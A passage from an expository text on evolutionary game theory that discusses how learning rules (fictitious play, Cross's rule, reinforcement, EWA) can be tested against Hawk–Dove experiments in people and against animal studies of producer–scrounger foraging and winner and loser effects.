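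With the payoffs that Oprea and colleagues used, Dove guarantees 3, and the weighted impulses towards Hawk and Dove are equally strong. A player whose opponents play Hawk with probability q then plays Hawk with probability 1 − q. A single population would settle at 50% Hawk instead of 67%. Two populations could rest at any pair of Hawk shares that add up to 100%, and nothing would push them towards full separation. The experiment does not directly refute the model, because its players responded to average behaviour rather than to one opponent at a time. But a model that works in games where everyone has to mix may not work in games where players can specialise.

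### Birds that search for food or join others

Animal behaviour researchers study the producer–scrounger game, which is closely related to Hawk–Dove but has losses that are easier to measure. Some members of a flock search for food and others join them to share it. Each joiner gets less food as more birds join.

In 2000, Kieron Mottley and Luc-Alain Giraldeau tested this with small finches called nutmeg mannikins. The cage had one side where birds could search and another where they could only join. The researchers fixed the number of birds on each side to measure how much food birds got from each tactic and predict the mixture at which both would do equally well. When the birds were free to choose sides, flocks moved towards that mixture over several days.

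Ten years later, Julie Morand-Ferron and Giraldeau examined whether learning produces these changes. They observed captive flocks of the same species in repeated trials under different feeding conditions. They found that birds adjusted their use of the two tactics with experience until the flock reached a stable mix.

This supports Harley's idea that learning can take a group to an equilibrium within the animals' lifetimes. It does not show that the animals use Harley's rule, because any rule that makes the tactic with the higher payoff more common would shift the flock's average in a similar way.

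### What winning and losing a fight does

Winner and loser effects occur in many species and carry over to opponents an animal has not met. Loser effects are often stronger and longer-lasting than winner effects.

Records of natural fights exaggerate these effects. Suppose half the animals in a population win 70% of their fights and the other half win 30%. An animal that has won once has a 58% chance of winning again, even if no animal learns from its fights. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding which animal wins. They pair an animal with a much smaller or much larger opponent, then test it against a stranger of its own size.

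Around 2000, Yuying Hsu and Larry Wolf arranged wins and losses for mangrove killifish. A fish's last two contests both affected its behaviour in the next one, and the most recent had the greater effect. Experience mainly changed whether the fish attacked or retreated early, and had little influence on who won once a fight had escalated. This suggests that experience altered the fish's readiness to play Hawk more than its fighting ability.

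Such results can exclude some rules, because the rules make different predictions about an animal that has just fought:

| Rule | Readiness to play Hawk after a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Falls | Falls |
| Cross's rule | Rises | Does not change |
| Reinforcement with an aspiration level | Rises | Falls |
| Estimating one's own strength | Rises | Falls |

A fictitious player responds only to the opponent's action. Both animals in a fight have just met a Hawk, so fictitious play should make neither more likely to play Hawk next time. A winner effect after a fight therefore counts against fictitious play on its own, and a loser effect counts against the simplest form of Cross's rule.

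The last two rules are harder to separate. An animal that fully allowed for its opponent's size would learn little from losing to a much larger one, but when researchers arrange such defeats, they do produce loser effects. Either animals allow only partly for size, or the unpleasantness of defeat itself matters. Tiredness and injury can also make a loser retreat, so researchers need to vary the time between contests. Ivan Chase and colleagues found in 1994 that the effect of a win in pumpkinseed sunfish was still present after 15 minutes but gone within an hour. A rule in which past results lose a fixed fraction of their weight with each contest cannot reproduce this unless they also lose weight over time.

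### Data that can tell the rules apart

A group average close to V/C is consistent with many updating rules, and it can hide cycles in people's play as well as in simulations. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports experiments with two three-action games in which average play was close to equilibrium but the data contained strong cycles.

Sequences of individual choices are more informative, but a player's existing preference can look like learning. Players who favour Dove are involved in most meetings between two Doves, so they will tend to play Dove again whether or not they are learning. It helps to compare what the same player does after playing Dove against a Dove and after playing Dove against a Hawk, since the player's own action is then the same in both cases.

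Rules that use only received payoffs predict that a player is less likely to switch to Hawk after meeting a Dove than after meeting a Hawk, while rules that use foregone payoffs predict the opposite.

Early rounds are the most useful for this test. In the earlier example of the hybrid model, an inexperienced player's probability of Hawk is 23 percentage points lower after meeting a Dove than after meeting a Hawk if δ = 0, and 55 points higher if δ = 1. For a player with 19 rounds of experience, it is only 2.5 points lower if δ = 0 and 6 points higher if δ = 1. Telling these two cases apart would take about 260 observations of each kind, more than most animals could provide.

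Another test is to add the same amount to every payoff. This changes neither V/C nor the behaviour of a player who uses fictitious play, but it can change the behaviour of anyone who gives foregone payoffs less weight. With δ = 0.5 and the payoffs used by Oprea and colleagues, the version of the hybrid model with growing attractions predicts that a large population will reach 83% Hawk. If players subtract the 3 points that Dove guarantees from every payoff, the prediction falls to 71%, close to the observed 69%. With δ = 1, the population settles at 67% in both cases. Researchers therefore cannot determine δ from the observed Hawk rate unless they also know what players treat as zero.

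Experimenters can also ask people what they believe. *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets* describes a 60-round game in which players stated what they expected their opponent to do in each round, with a financial incentive to be accurate. These stated beliefs can be used in a belief-based model in place of estimates inferred from past play. Some players faced the same opponent throughout and others faced a new one each round, which helps separate what players learn about one opponent from what they learn about people in general.

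A Dove that gives way to a Hawk has to guess its foregone payoff. Ho, Wang and Camerer, in *Individual Differences in EWA Learning with Partial Payoff Information*, compared three guesses a player might make: the last payoff it received from the other action, the true foregone payoff, or the average of the possible ones. All three improved the EWA model's predictions. When the researchers estimated parameters for each person separately, people fell into two groups, neither of which matched pure reinforcement or pure belief learning.

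For wild animals, the greatest obstacle is measuring C. Money and seeds are easy to count, but a fight can use up energy and time, expose an animal to predators and reduce its future offspring. Serious injuries may account for most of C and still be rare. If one fight in a hundred causes a serious injury, researchers need to observe about 2,500 fights to estimate the injury rate to within 20%. They must then estimate how much each injury reduces reproduction.

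Any error in C directly affects the predicted Hawk rate. If V is 4 and C could be anywhere from 5 to 20, the mixed equilibrium could be anywhere from 80% to 20% Hawk, so almost any observed rate would seem to agree with the theory. If C were calculated from the observed Hawk rate, the prediction would automatically match that rate.

It is easier to test how the share of Hawks responds to a change in the resource than to test its absolute level. If V rises by half and C stays the same, the equilibrium share of Hawks should also rise by half, whatever the value of C, as long as V remains below C. The researcher still has to know how much the animals value the extra food, since a 50% larger portion may be worth less than 50% more to an animal that is nearly full.
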